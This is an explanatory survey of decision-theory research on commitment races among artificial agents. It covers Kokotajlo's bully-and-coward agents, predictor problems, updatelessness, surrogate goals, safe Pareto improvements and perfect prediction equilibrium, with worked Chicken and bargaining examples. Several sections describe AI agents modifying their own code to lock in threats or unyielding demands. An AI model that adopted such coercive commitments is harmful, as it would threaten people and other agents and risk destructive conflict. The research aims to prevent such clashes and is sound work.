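Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a general form of this difficulty, the commitment race, in which each party gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and do not care whether someone's past malice created their options. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation.

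As with Stackelberg leaders, who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far. A driver who threw out her steering wheel an hour ago has no advantage over a rival who hasn't heard about it. But if he can predict her, she may influence him with a commitment she hasn't made yet.

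This creates pressure to commit before thinking, because thinking about what a rival will do can reveal his commitments. Once a driver works out that her rival will drive straight, her best reply is to swerve, so she may do better to commit before working it out. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players do best together if both keep waiting, but each gains by stopping a little before the other. Here, waiting lets the agents learn more, and stopping means committing.

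Updateless choice does not remove the pressure to commit early. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that a real agent must still decide how long to think first because it doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything at the time.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example with two artificial agents. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, which is the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out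 war.

The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose the agents have 100 units of energy to divide, each unit is worth the same to either of them, and the second agent has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 66.7 and the second 33.3, so each gets two thirds of the most it could have had. If each agent holds to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 and neither can back down, even though both are trying to be fair.

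Kokotajlo does not claim that such disasters are the most likely outcome, and he says he holds his claims weakly. One objection is that people rarely carry out terrible threats. He replies that a program can make a drastic commitment just by altering its own code. Programs may also be able to prove their commitments more easily than people can, and some may be hard to retaliate against. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

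### An agent who can work out the forecast

Being good at prediction can put an agent at a disadvantage even in Newcomb's problem. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it presented such a case, called "agent simulates predictor", in *Example decision theory problem* (2011).

In this version, the Predictor lacks the computing power to simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how she decides and how much she can compute. She can simulate the Predictor completely and finds out before choosing whether it filled the opaque box. She then no longer regards the contents as depending on her choice, so she takes both boxes whatever the simulation showed. The Predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating her, so it leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000. If she had been unable to work out the prediction and had reasoned like Yudkowsky's Gloria, she would have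 taken one box and got the million.

The Predictor forecasts that she will take two boxes, she takes two boxes, and her simulation correctly shows the Predictor making that forecast. So the story does not assume that the Predictor both succeeds and fails, as some readers suspected.

A better response is that her important decision comes before the simulation, when she can still choose how to respond to the result. Suppose she adopts a policy of taking one box whatever the simulation shows. The Predictor can work this out and fills the box, and she then takes only that box, knowing the million is there. This is the policy that does best with transparent boxes. But she must settle on it before she calculates the forecast, and she needs some calculation to see that it is a good policy.

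One of the later posts collected on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is about whether the problem is fair. It seems fair by Yudkowsky's test, provided that the Predictor uses what it knows about the agent's methods only to predict her choice. Anyone it expects to take one box finds the million, however powerful her computer is.

In Chicken, a driver who foresees her rival's every move and always makes the best reply is at a disadvantage. Her rival knows this about her, so he drives straight and she swerves. Kovařík and colleagues found that the simulated player becomes the leader, so if both drivers can predict, each would rather be predicted than predict the other.

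### Learning and being steered

In 2024, decision theorists debated whether very capable agents could avoid these problems by being updateless. The sceptics argued that an agent who lets her acts depend on a piece of information can respond better to the world, but other agents may be able to exploit this to steer her. For example, a driver who always does the opposite of her rival never crashes, but a rival who knows this will drive straight, forcing her to swerve. If she instead always drives straight, she can't be steered, but she will crash into anyone with the same policy.

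If she learns everything first and then decides which information to use, her rival can still use what she learns to steer her, unless her decision doesn't depend on it, in which case she has fixed her policy in advance. At some point she has to decide, with limited knowledge, what her later acts may depend on. That decision will reflect what she believes at the time, and agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

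Defenders of updateless choice replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so information could harm it only if someone set out to punish it for learning. The sceptics accepted that the agent can safely learn, but worried that its earlier self's wishes rest on beliefs that may have been poor. The reply does not answer this worry, since an agent that decided too early to drive straight against everyone will keep doing so after it learns better.

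Another proposal was a compromise in which an agent ignores her observations but uses the result of every calculation, so she has no reason to avoid thinking. But a rival who doesn't follow the same rule, and commits before he calculates, might still exploit her.

A third suggestion was that an agent who learns of a hostile commitment should not always give way to it. Suppose she is known to drive straight with probability x against a driver who has thrown out his wheel. He then expects a payoff of 3 × (1 − x) from committing. If x is above one third, this is less than the 2 he would get if both swerved. If he foresees this, and can count on her to swerve when he keeps his wheel, he won't commit. But her willingness to crash is itself a commitment, and if he threw out his wheel before he could learn of it, they will crash more than a third of the time.

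### Revising a commitment

Making commitments revocable can prevent harmful clashes, but any right to revoke a commitment reduces its effect on those who know about that right. Suppose two artificial agents each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. If each had promised to back down on discovering that the demands were incompatible, the clash would do no harm. But a rival who knew about such a promise would demand 60% and wait for the other agent to back down.

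Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose a narrower exception for possibilities the agent had not thought of when she committed. Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice sees a predictor's move before making her own. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he has driven straight, and −10 if they crash. The predictor foresees her policy perfectly and makes his best reply to it. If her policy is to drive straight whatever he does, he swerves, so she is the leader even though she moves second.

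Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and drive straight no matter what her policy is. Let c be the prior probability that Alice gives to meeting one. Then

Always drive straight: −10 × c

Swerve if he drives straight: −1

The second policy is better if c is above 1/10. (With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, c would have to be above 2/3, because there a crash is only a little worse than giving way.)

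Alice does not at first consider that the predictor might be crazy, so she adopts the policy of always driving straight. She thinks of this possibility only when she sees him drive straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior probability she should have given to crazy predictors had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. She does not let what she has just seen him do raise that probability, so she remains updateless about everything except the possibility she had missed.

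Open-mindedness can be exploited. If Alice would swerve once she had thought of crazy predictors, a normal predictor will drive straight to make her think of them, and she will get −1 against him instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the policy. If c is 0.2, Alice expects −2 if she refuses to reconsider but gets −1 if she reconsiders, even though normal predictors then exploit her.

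The proposal doesn't specify how Alice should arrive at her revised prior. This matters in a race because a rival could adopt a strange strategy just to make others take it into account. One answer is that Alice would have wanted to consider that strategy from the start if she had known about it. This justifies her swerving, but rivals could still race to be the strange predictor she swerves for. Macé and colleagues also note that she might do better to become closed-minded, for example if other agents find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

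### Making the crash less costly

Other researchers accept that agents may make incompatible commitments and try to limit the damage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this approach to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the organisation in 2016, and to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann that introduced the term "surrogate goal".

Suppose an agent who expects threats adopts a new goal, that nobody should smash a certain worthless vase, and becomes as likely to give in to threats against the vase as to threats against herself. As long as a threatener would rather smash the vase than hurt her, he will threaten the vase. He gets his way as often as before, but if he ever carries out the threat, he smashes the vase instead of hurting her.

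Oesterheld later developed a more general concept, the safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines it as a change to the players' strategies that necessarily leaves all of them better off. The players do not have to agree on a fair division, so the two artificial agents with different standards of fairness could both accept such a change.

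Suppose the drivers in Chicken hand over to automatic cars that drive as they would have driven, except that two cars heading straight for each other brake and merely scrape. Each driver then gets 0.5 instead of 0. If the drivers commit as often as before, a quarter of games end in a scrape and each driver's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.625. But they may commit more often now that a collision costs less. In the new mixed equilibrium,

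3 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

so p is 2/3, and each driver expects only 1.33. The softer collision has made both of them worse off. To benefit from it, they have to go on bargaining as if a collision were as bad as before.

Each party will therefore want assurance that the other will not demand more because a clash would now do less harm. They may also have to agree on one of many possible improvements, some better for one party and some for the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who submit programs that can read each other. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if she had conceded everything.

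Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If she adopts her surrogate goal first and then decides how much to demand, she has a stake in the threats her demands may provoke. If she first sets the demands for a successor who will care only about the vase, she can make them high at little risk to herself, and other parties may refuse to cooperate. An agent who rushes to commit could therefore lose the chance to use surrogate goals.

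### Whether capable agents would race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that there is no real time pressure. An agent has to commit before it simulates its rival and sees the rival's commitment, but it can put off the simulation for as long as it likes. Both sides can therefore think carefully and commit before simulating each other.

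They might still make demands that overlap slightly, and the post suggests a way to keep the damage small. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share, s, then satisfies

s = 49 − ½ × (51 − s)

which gives s = 47. The further punishment discourages either side from demanding 70% in the hope that the other will ask for only 30%.

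The losses under this rule are small only when the demands add up to little more than 100%. If each side demands (50 + d)%, each ends up with (50 − 3d)%, so demands of 60% leave each with 20%. The agents that disagreed about bargaining solutions, with demands of 66.7% and 50%, would end up with 33.3% and 16.7% and destroy half the energy. The post assumes that superintelligent agents can guess each other's demands accurately. But greater ability may not help much when the rival is equally able, just as getting better at Go does not make it easier to beat a copy of oneself.

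The author soon became less confident, for two reasons. First, an agent may be unable to think about a rival without imagining it accurately enough to be influenced by it. Second, some rivals may have made themselves as unyielding as a rock with an ultimatum written on it. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that became unyielding before learning of the exception. This would avoid some damaging fights, and it would not encourage anyone to become unyielding, since anyone who knew of the exception would not qualify. But if agents reason this way, unyielding rivals get their way, and the race may return. By 16 April the author called this a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the punishment rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

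A reader of the post argued that refusing the rock's terms punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer reverse it. If most rocks were once agents seeking an unfair advantage, people will learn to refuse them all. Refusal deters an agent from becoming a rock only if the agent can foresee it, so it doesn't work against one that became a rock without considering how others would respond.

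### When every player foresees every other

Commitment races arise because the parties commit in ignorance of each other. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) instead consider games in which every player knows how the game will end and how the others reason. Each player also assumes that if she moved differently, the earlier players would have foreseen it and responded. Fourny and his coauthors call this one-boxer rationality and compare it to a Stackelberg competition in which the past is the follower, but they do not claim that anyone causally affects the past.

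Their example is a game of trust. Peter can decline to deal with Mary, and both get 0. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them both 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. As in McClennen's game of Row and Column, the standard analysis is that the first player will not trust the second, so both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues instead ask which outcome could occur if both players foresaw it. They rule out an outcome if a player who foresaw it would have made a different move that guaranteed him more. Peter would have declined if he had foreseen Mary cheating, because declining gives him 0 instead of −1, so they eliminate cheating. Peter then gets 0 if he declines and 1 if he trusts her, so he trusts her. Mary cooperates because cooperation is the only outcome left after his move.

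Fourny and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The proof covers finite two-player games in which the players move in turn and see every earlier move, chance plays no part, and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. They say it extends easily to more players.

The proof assumes that Mary reasons this way and does not show that she ought to. A causal decision theorist in her place would say that Peter has already trusted her, so cheating earns her 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues accept that such a person is also rational, in a different way. Their result applies only when it is common knowledge that all the players are one-boxers.

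The proof also doesn't cover drivers who choose at the same time, as in ordinary Chicken. It does apply if one driver moves first and the other sees the move. The first driver would have swerved if she had foreseen a crash, so the proof rules out a crash. Driving straight then guarantees her 3, more than she could get by swerving, so she drives straight and the second driver swerves.

In the example from Macé and colleagues, Alice also moves second and faces a perfect predictor, but the predictor gives way. He swerves because of what she would do if he drove straight, though she never has to do it. Under perfect prediction equilibrium, her plan for that situation would have no influence, because the theory includes no assumptions about positions the players never reach. So even when the players have perfect foresight, who leads depends on whether they respond to choices the other player never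 has to make.
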